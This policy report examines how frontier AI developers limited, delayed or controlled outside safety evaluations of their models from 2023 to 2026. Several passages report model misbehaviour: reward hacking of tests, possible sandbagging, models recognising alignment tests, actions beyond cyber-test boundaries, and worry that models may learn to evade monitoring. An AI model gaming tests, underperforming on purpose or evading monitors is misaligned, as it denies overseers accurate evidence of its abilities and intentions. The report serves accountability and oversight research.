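# Removal of third-party evaluators and auditors before high-stakes AI releases

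## Who tests AI models from outside, and how they can be removed

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI model, or a review of the safety work behind it, by an organisation outside the company that built the model. A pre-release evaluation happens before customers or the public can use the model, while the developer can still fix a fault, add a safeguard or delay the launch. This report concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

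Evaluators typically give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and others check for misconduct, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Developers run such tests themselves, and outsiders add specialist knowledge and new ways of probing. Outsiders need the developer's permission, and NPR found no law that obliges a developer to let them in. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does call for outside evaluation, but companies are free not to sign it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

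### The evaluators and who pays them

Nonprofits do much of the best-known work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, Transluce studies what goes on inside a model, and SecureBio tests models for dangerous knowledge of biology. These groups are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, and that only a few hundred people, including government staff, work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier models.

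Philanthropies and developers fund outside evaluators in varying proportions. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access and free tokens, the units of text by which developers meter use. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that such benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover its costs and takes no funding for other assessments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers every assessor compensation, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the result.

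Commercial testers depend on fees, and their obvious customer is the developer whose model they test. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning from accounting. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Scale AI, a commercial tester, announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI) under which developers could test their models with Scale and then choose whether to share the results with the government.

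Government institutes are publicly funded, so they do not need developers' money, but they still need access to developers' models and a government that wants the work done. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISI has considerably less. Both belong to an international network of ten members, whose best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

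### A pre-release evaluation, step by step

An outside evaluation begins with a contract. OpenAI's assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the excerpts the company has published define confidential material broadly. It includes unreleased models, their outputs, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract itself. Assessors may use their results in research and academic publications only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. Another excerpt exempts results obtained from a model version that is already public. OpenAI calls these excerpts illustrative. Most other contracts in the field are not public.

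The two sides also agree on which model, risks and claims the outsider will examine, and for how many days. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, says an outsider can check the developer's own tests and reasoning, apply its own methods, or contribute expertise that the developer lacks. The choice among these limits what the outsider can find. Someone who reviews methods may notice that a biology test measures textbook knowledge when it should measure the ability to make a weapon, but will not catch a bug that appears only when the test runs. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its attempts to fine-tune its open-weight model gpt-oss for harm, reasoning that few organisations beyond the big laboratories had the infrastructure to repeat them.

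The developer gives evaluators a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training, usually through an interface to its own servers. Early delivery gives evaluators more time, but the model may keep changing, so their findings may describe a version that nobody will use. If the checkpoint arrives late, they have only days to test it. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

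Testing a current model involves having it work through long tasks with tools, inside a "harness" of software that keeps its memory and retries failed steps. Both the harness and the token budget affect the score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking exercise by UK AISI in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out successes that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given three weeks or less usually have to drop re-runs, debugging and new test designs. Brundage and colleagues list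 more mundane problems, such as very low usage limits, interface bugs that appear only after hours of running, and developers who swap in a weaker model without notice.

The developer reads the evaluator's draft report before publication. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information for redaction but does not let them remove unfavourable results, and it states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. OpenAI's terms are stricter and require its approval before publication. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular published after such a review.

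The developer usually publishes a summary of the evaluator's findings in the system card, its own report on a model's capabilities, risks and tests. Sometimes the evaluator also publishes a full report on its site. Some system cards do not name the evaluator.

The developer makes the release decision. Outside findings can influence it. For example, Brundage and colleagues credit UK AISI and CAISI with finding safety issues that developers fixed before launch. But under the usual arrangement, the developer does not have to wait for the report or act on it.

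### What each level of access allows an evaluator to conclude

At the shallowest level, an evaluator can only put questions to the finished model with all its safeguards on. If the model gives dangerous help, the evaluator has shown that it can, but the evaluator learns little about its abilities from a refusal, because a safeguard may have blocked an answer the model could have given. The results describe the product as an ordinary user meets it, and clever prompting may still get past safeguards that stopped the evaluator.

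Testing a version of the model without safeguards, often called "helpful-only", lets an evaluator tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. The evaluator can also estimate what the model would offer someone who had broken its safeguards, and can judge how much the safeguards achieve by testing both versions. Such testing also carries risk. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests, and said that safeguards are deliberately lowered for some tests of this kind.

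Visible reasoning, the text a model produces on its way to an answer, gives some evidence of why it behaved as it did. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might block its deployment. The model answered correctly, which looked reassuring. In 52% of those samples, however, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, against 0% in the comparison condition. From the answers alone, Apollo would not have known of this reason to doubt the result.

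An evaluator with deeper access may see the probabilities the model assigns to each next word, retrain the model on custom data, or examine its activations and weights, which are the numbers inside the network. Retraining can bring out abilities that prompting misses. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that inspecting a model's internal mechanism can show whether it does the right thing for the right reason, which is stronger assurance than good behaviour on a sample of questions. Details of the training data help an evaluator guess which dangerous skills the model may have learned and where to look for them. Developers reasonably worry about theft, since a hostile evaluator could reverse-engineer the design or copy the weights. Secure rooms and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers reduce that risk.

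Staff interviews, logs and board minutes can show what questioning a model cannot, such as whether its developer monitors internal use, follows its own safety policy or has left an incident out of the system card. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of only one staff interview in the deepest outside evaluations, along with some non-public documents and private assurances from companies on specific points.

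One kind of access cannot simply replace another. An evaluator who has every document but cannot inspect the model's internals may miss a hidden trigger planted in its weights. Extensive documentation is also of little use to an evaluator who has only four days to read it.

### Why METR said it had not audited GPT-4

People often use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably, which makes developers look better than they should. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. In an audit, which is more demanding, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a stated standard. A hacking test with a published score is an evaluation,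 and it becomes part of an audit when someone uses it to reach a formal conclusion about the developer's claims.

People began to describe METR as an auditor after its team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, work that METR dates to March 2023. METR replied that these were informal pilots or research collaborations and provided no meaningful oversight. The work was all under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the laboratories what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to inform deployment. The team also lacked sufficient access to GPT-4. According to OpenAI's system card, it could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which had a longer context and solved some problems better.

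METR now lists 15 model evaluation reports, the latest on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Twelve involved a partnership with the developer, and the other three, all on Chinese models, had no company involvement. OpenAI has given METR access to reasoning traces since GPT-5. METR has also reviewed developers' risk assessments, and in one case it read an unredacted safety document and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four "AI Assurance Levels", but they write that frontier AI auditing in their full sense does not yet exist. In 2026 METR added two rounds of risk assessment exercises. That September, Anthropic announced the first evaluators embedded in its offices, from the consulting firm Accenture. METR still describes its model evaluations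 as partly a way to pilot arrangements for outside evaluators, and developers still decide whether to take part.

### Six forms of removal

"Removal" here means any act by a developer or government that refuses, delays, narrows, suppresses or ends an outside evaluation. The public loses different things depending on the form of removal.

| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | The evaluator gets no pre-release test at all | Hypothetical: a developer turns down a government institute's request to see a model before launch |
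| Delayed | Access comes too late to affect the release | Developers change a system and admit evaluators only after customers have it, a practice Brundage and colleagues describe |
| Narrowed in scope | The evaluator gets fewer days, versions, tools or topics | OpenAI let METR's team question early versions of GPT-4 but not fine-tune them |
| Restricted in publishing | The evaluator finishes the work but cannot freely report it | Contract terms at OpenAI require written approval before publication |
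| Halted midway | The developer or a government stops a test in progress | Hypothetical: a developer cancels an evaluator's login on the fourth day of ten |
| Repeal of a legal duty | Lawmakers or officials abolish an obligation to admit evaluators | Hypothetical: a parliament strikes out a clause that obliges developers to hire an auditor |

An evaluator may also withdraw voluntarily. SecureBio reserves the right to decline an evaluation if it sees inadequate protection against harmful use of its tests. It can be hard to tell whether a withdrawal is voluntary, because developers have most of the bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that they can almost dictate terms. An evaluator that rejects a three-day window chooses to leave, but the developer set the window. It seems fairest to ask who set the condition that ended or shrank the work. On GPT-6 Astra,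 OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and in the end it had four. This is closer to narrowing than to withdrawal, because SecureBio reduced the scope under a window far shorter than the 20 days that are often necessary according to AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard.

### What the evidence can show

System cards and evaluators' disclosures are the best source for what happened in a particular case, such as how many days evaluators had, which version they tested, and what the developer withheld. They rarely establish a motive. Contracts show what a developer may do, but a clause that requires approval doesn't prove that anyone has used it to suppress a finding. Similarly, laws set out duties but don't show whether companies comply. Accounts from unnamed insiders may be the only evidence of a motive, but they remain allegations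 until a document or a named witness supports them.

Whether removing an evaluator causes harm is a separate question. Incident records show that a model misbehaved, but they don't establish that a longer or deeper test would have caught the fault. Findings by evaluators who were given access show what outside testing can catch, but they overrepresent developers willing to allow it and results that were published. Experiments can vary access while keeping the model the same, though usually in simpler settings than a real launch. Theory can help predict how an evaluator who fears losing access ought to behave, but not how many evaluators behave that way.

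This evidence probably undercounts removals, because an evaluator whose contract makes its own terms confidential may be unable to report that a developer cut the work short. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them, and Brundage and colleagues could not tell whether those assessors are free to discuss their work.

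## Outside tests that developers shortened, limited or skipped, 2023 to mid-2026

### The early access that Britain expected

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, told London Tech Week that AI laboratories had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety, the New Statesman reported. That November he announced that leading laboratories and governments would work together on testing new models before release, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. One press account of his speech listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind among the companies that had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave to his taskforce, the forerunner of UK AISI, but nobody published the text of an agreement.

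In the spring of 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, and Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute a chance to test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American regulations. Sources at other laboratories cited the risk of leaking trade secrets and slowing launches.

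These companies probably gave little or no early access, since they offered reasons for this instead of denying it. Whether they broke a promise is much less clear. After readers challenged the newsletter on this point, its writer conceded that the companies had probably violated the spirit of some verbal agreement but no specific written commitment. One reader suspected that the "agreement" was only a session on safety testing at the summit.

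Later accounts give the Politico story only limited support. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* repeats that three of the four major developers failed to provide the access UK AISI had requested, but it cites recent reporting for this, so it doesn't confirm the story independently. UK AISI's first published test results, announced in May 2024 in its *Fourth progress report*, covered models that were already public. This fits the story, though UK AISI may also have run tests that it was not free to describe.

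Later in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both signed memorandums promising the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. By April 2025, OpenAI was giving early versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to the US and UK government institutes. Both tested the models on hacking and biology. The UK institute also tested them on chemistry and their ability to act autonomously, and it received an early version of the safeguards. After that, disputes about OpenAI mostly concerned how much time outside testers had, what they could see and what they could publish.

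### Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and GPT-4.1

Google DeepMind, the only company presented favourably in the 2024 story, faced a complaint a year later. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Google published a six-page card three weeks later, which one governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome", and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at an international summit in 2024. Signatories had promised to report their models' capabilities and risk assessments publicly and to disclose whether outside organisations, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing.

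Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. It had called the March version a "preview", and it said in May that a detailed technical report would come with the final version. So the dispute is partly about what counts as a release. The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model. This seems the right definition for outside testing, because faults in a preview also reach users.

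The letter also complained that Google would not confirm whether UK AISI had tested the model. A spokesperson then told Nolan that UK AISI and other third parties do test Google's models and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The spokesperson gave no dates, so it is unclear whether those tests came before the March launch. The record supports the charge that Google's disclosure was late and sparse, but it doesn't show that Google excluded any outside testers.

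Two other releases that spring are harder still to classify. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and safety researchers criticized it too. OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. Without fuller documentation, readers in April 2025 could not tell whether outside groups had tested either model privately or not at all.

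### Days instead of months at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarise the story. According to City AM, evaluators had six months to test GPT-4, but by April 2025 they sometimes had less than a week. An unnamed current tester called this "reckless".

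Critics also objected to testing checkpoints while the model was still changing. A former technical employee called this bad practice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

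OpenAI's launch of o3 and o4-mini a few days later allows a partial check of the anonymous accounts, because the parties are named and the testing time is public. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that METR had tested earlier checkpoints over 15 days and had received a subset of OpenAI's internal results to help it interpret its own. METR called this "a relatively short time", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It added that it had used only simple software around the model and expected more effort to produce higher scores. Fifteen days is far below six months but longer than the "less than a week" in the anonymous accounts, so METR's case supports the report's general claim that testing time shrank, but not its most extreme figure.

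The short window left two things unknown at release. The first was how capable the models were at their best. METR had the same problem with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. It found no capabilities beyond those of the best public model, but "could not confidently upper-bound" what o1-preview could do. A short test with basic tools establishes only the minimum a model can do, and a developer needs an estimate closer to the maximum to decide whether the model is safe to release.

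METR also could not tell whether o3 had deliberately underperformed. It saw no sign of this in the outputs, but OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that underperformance might not show in outputs alone. METR had no access to the model's reasoning, so more testing time alone would not have settled the question.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, went further than any shortening. Asked in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, whether it had commissioned independent organisations to test its model for dangerous capabilities before release, it answered no. The answer comes with no reason. It is a rare case in which the company itself documents that it skipped outside testing, and it leaves no room for the confidential tests that might lie behind Google's or Meta's silence, unless a government ran one without a commission.

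### Better access to GPT-5, and what OpenAI redacted

Outside reviewers spent several weeks on OpenAI's fine-tuning of the open-weight gpt-oss, released in August 2025. Their recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. Few developers give outsiders a written response like this. But the reviewers still depended on experiments that OpenAI had run. According to METR's list of publications, METR's own summary of its review appeared on 23 October, more than two months after OpenAI released the weights, which nobody can recall once people have copied them.

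METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5. OpenAI gave METR all the key background information it requested and, for some assessments, the model's reasoning traces. METR also wrote an "assurance checklist", a set of questions to OpenAI about the model. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities and the monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. It shared an interim report with OpenAI on 1 August and published its evaluation on 7 August.

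Before publication METR removed some material after OpenAI's review. Sato, a METR employee, listed the removals when a reader asked about them online:

- further details and specific wording of the assurance checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about the interim report

He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that he thought such a review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight. There is no evidence to the contrary. But the cuts removed some material that a sceptical reader would want. METR trusted its measurements more because of OpenAI's checklist answers, and the public cannot read the full questions and answers to judge whether that trust was justified.

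METR was one of many outside testers of GPT-5. More than 400 external testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours trying to break the model and its safeguards, and Microsoft's team spent several weeks on it. OpenAI designed the campaigns, each to inform a specific hypothesis about the model's safety. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so a survey that includes only testers with no financial ties to the developer, as the Future of Life Institute's does, would not count Microsoft's testing.

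### Apollo steps back from Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research ran preliminary tests on Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it in February 2026. Apollo found no instances of egregious misalignment, according to its statement as quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026). But the model too often recognised that it was being tested. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says Apollo "walked away empty-handed", unable to produce meaningful results, and objects that Anthropic treated this as a procedural footnote.

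This is a contrast case, because Anthropic gave Apollo access and these accounts attribute the obstacle to the model's behaviour. They give no sign that a developer cancelled a login or blocked a report. The contrast is imperfect, since the developer controls the launch date and an evaluator with more time might design tests that a model doesn't recognise. For the public, the result was much the same as if the test had not been run, because Apollo, a leading specialist in AI deception, could offer no useful verdict on the model.

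Readers may mistake such an episode for a pass. In its risk report on the same model, Anthropic argued that its alignment assessment, which drew partly on "external testing", had found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals, a claim METR (2026) quotes in its review of the report. If that external testing includes Apollo's preliminary work, the work adds very little support, since a test that the model recognizes as a test would probably find nothing whether or not the model had such goals. METR published its review on 12 March, the month after the launch, so the review could not have informed the decision to release.

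### A report that any company could leave

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks of the AI agents they used internally, in an exercise not tied to any release. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies decided what non-public information it could disclose, published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

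None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, though each could keep its secrets out of the text. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR considers this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that had required it to submit certain reports for approval, and that seems correct.

Any participant could, however, withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have announced the withdrawal. The published list of the four companies that stayed therefore does not show whether a fifth joined and left. xAI is not on the list, and an outsider cannot tell whether METR never asked it, it declined, or it dropped out partway through.

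Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was subjective. It did not note the removal of several details that supported its main claims. METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. This influenced both the option to exit silently and how rarely METR contested redactions. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions.

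The first of those reasons for leaving out a claim is ordinary good practice, since no careful evaluator should publish what it cannot defend. The public loses more when METR avoids comparisons. METR had read the private evidence from all four developers, but someone who wants to know which one monitors its agents worst has to find another source.

### Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI was the only non-American government organisation to receive it for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Other governments' networks faced the same risk, but their institutes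 had to rely on what UK AISI published. British access did not last, just as it had not in 2024. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute.

METR had some of the best access of the period for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a second version that METR calls "railfree" (presumably one with safeguards removed), the raw reasoning, a guide to running the model in OpenAI's own software harness, and updated answers to the questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report. On o3, METR had worked with earlier checkpoints and without the reasoning. But METR warns at the start of the GPT-5.6 Sol report that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal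 team still had to review and approve the post.

METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential information and would not judge conclusions about safety. It reports making no changes to its conclusions or tone in response to OpenAI's review, and no other changes it considered problematic. It could also publish anything that relied only on information that was public by then. But OpenAI had the legal right to block publication of conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

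That right matters more here because METR did not consider its own measurements of the model's abilities robust. Its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement was based partly on the long-term trend in capabilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. To the extent that those scores were not public, OpenAI could have blocked the opposite conclusion. Nothing suggests that it would have, but readers learn less from even an honest evaluator's good news when the developer could have suppressed bad news.

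Even generous access to the model left a further gap. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's misbehaviour, but it worried that a later model might misbehave less visibly because training had taught it to evade monitoring. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

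The table sets the main arrangements side by side. The Frontier Risk Report was not tied to a release but is included for comparison.

| Release | Outside tester | Time allowed | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, 2024 | UK AISI | None before release, according to Politico | None before release | Did not arise |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | UK AISI and unnamed others, according to Google in August | No dates in Google's statement | No details in Google's statement | No details in Google's statement |
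| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints, some internal results, no reasoning traces | OpenAI's approval needed for pre-release results |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Requested background information, reasoning traces in some tests | After OpenAI's review, with redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | METR | One-month assessment window | Top internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | No company veto over the report; companies controlled their own non-public information |
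| Mythos, April 2026 | UK AISI | Findings out six days after the announcement | The unreleased model | Institute released its findings |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No figure in METR's summary | Final checkpoint, "railfree" version, raw reasoning | Approval by OpenAI's communications and legal team |

METR's access to OpenAI's models clearly deepened between o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's power over publication changed little. The time allowed for testing is harder to compare. Three weeks on GPT-5 was an improvement on 15 days, but Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released after GPT-5, had a week or less.

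### Why counts of outside testing mislead

Cases like these cannot show how common outside testing is, because people tend to write about disputes and the most open collaborations. Surveys and transparency scores don't solve this problem, because they measure something narrower.

In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether independent organisations had tested a given model before release for the dangers the company had prioritised, with follow-up questions on access, time and publication. It counted organisations as independent only if they had no financial or governance ties to the company. Of the three companies whose answers appear side by side, two answered yes and xAI answered no. These answers don't establish a rate of two in three, because three companies are far too few and the answers are self-reported.

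Even the two positive answers mean different things. OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo and the security firm Pattern Labs, and described what each had tested. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, ticked the box for testing that had been commissioned, but wrote that it "intended" to share the model with certain independent organisations and preferred not to name them. It reported access of more than three weeks, with safety filters off and no limits on use. OpenAI reported deeper access, including a "helpful-only" or base model, but for a shorter period, more than two weeks, and with a cap on the rate of queries. Outsiders cannot check a test by an unnamed organisation, and Zhipu's wording leaves it unclear whether the test had happened yet.

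OpenAI's longer answers are more useful than its ticked boxes, which on their own would suggest that it allows free publication. It ticked the option that lets evaluators publish without prior approval, but explained that this applies only to tests of the released model, which is consistent with its contracts. It also said it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, though it shows evaluators any summary of their work before release.

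The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by the Stanford University research centre CRFM, scores what developers disclose, with one point or none for each indicator. CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes two indicators that bear on outside testing of o3. The first normally requires a developer to name whoever analysed the model before release and to disclose any payment and the terms, including who controls the results. The assessors noted that OpenAI had named its evaluators but had not disclosed the terms or any payment.

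OpenAI received the point on the second indicator, which requires figures on all the parties a developer has contracted to evaluate risks. The assessors credited it with disclosing two contracted parties, although the system card they quoted names five outside organisations. This is a fairly generous reading of a rule that requires a complete count, and it suggests that a point on this indicator shows little more than that some names are public.

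A developer can also earn either point by disclosing that no outsider took part. That rule is sensible for an index of transparency, but it means a company that skipped outside testing and said so could outscore one that let in five evaluators and kept the contracts private. The index is therefore an unreliable way to rank companies by how much outside testing takes place.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 partnerships, all concerning models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It lists no model evaluation reports on systems from Google, Meta or xAI. Google and Meta both took part in the Frontier Risk Report, and METR names xAI among the companies that have provided it with access and free tokens, so this gap doesn't show that those three kept METR out. The list also has no model evaluation report between November 2025 and June 2026. METR spent part of those months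 reviewing private evidence from the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report and part of them reviewing Anthropic's risk reports.

All of these counts rely on tests that took place or companies willing to answer questions. They omit evaluators who asked for access and got no reply, and evaluators whose contracts forbid any mention that a developer cut a test short. METR's silent exit option would also hide a withdrawal. Counting exclusions would require a record of who requested access, when, and what the developer answered. The British lawmakers asked Google for part of this in 2025, when they requested the name of every government agency and outside tester involved in each release, with exact testing timelines. Such a list would reveal a four-day testing window, but it would still omit refused requests.

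## Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, September to December 2026

By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised outside evaluators something like the deep internal access that METR had said ordinary pre-release tests lacked. The contracts the two companies drew up that autumn were narrower than those promises, much more so at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

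Anthropic was the first of the two companies to commit to embedded evaluators, on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, and that outsiders should be able to check whether they were doing so. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" whatever its competitors chose, and gave METR as an example of a suitable group. The team would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. It would look at the training process as well as the finished model.

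Evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and they could approach employees directly, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They would publish "without editorial control". Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Amodei conceded a limitation of Anthropic's own model cards and risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

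The pledge covered employee-like access and a right to publish, and a company could honour either without the other. Employee-like access lets an evaluator see what an employee sees. But employees don't normally publish what they learn at work, so the public gains nothing from this access unless the evaluator can also publish.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that he liked the idea of giving outside evaluators employee-like access and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence" over publication, Reuters reports. The company also said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information.

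Agreeing on the scope first is good practice for a two-week test of a finished model, but it fits badly with employee-like access. An evaluator whose contract covers one system cannot follow up an odd finding by looking at another, as an employee in a risk team usually can. Much of the later trouble at OpenAI was about this restriction.

### Who would control the reports

In mid-October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. This is close to the opposite of what both had said in September. The sources' account is an allegation, though the companies' replies support part of it.

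The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets in their reports, or take them to a rival after working inside the company. One of the two people described precautions under discussion. A company employee might watch the embedded team as it worked, and an evaluator embedded at one company might have to stay away from the others until that work ended. Neither precaution is unreasonable, but both have drawbacks. Employees are less likely to mention a worry to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. A group as small as METR would soon run out of senior people if each could work at only one company at a time.

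OpenAI had in fact already tried the first precaution. In a pilot review that summer, it had METR's and Redwood Research's people accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. (Redwood Research is another AI safety nonprofit.)

Another source, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. This overlap is probably the hardest part of the problem, and it remains even when both sides act in good faith. For example, competitors would want to know the rewards a developer uses in training, but those rewards are also some of the best evidence of whether the developer has accidentally taught a model to deceive.

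Both people said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, according to one of them, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Reuters reports no similar progress at OpenAI. The change came days before the story ran, so publication did not cause it, though reporters' questions may have helped.

Neither company denied the report outright. Anthropic said that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions, so the phrase may have described some. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For firms new to the work, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports while the two sides got to know each other. Anthropic thus confirmed that it wanted the power to block reports,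 at least those from new firms.

OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot doesn't fit this description well. CNA reports that METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page internal report and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Both said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

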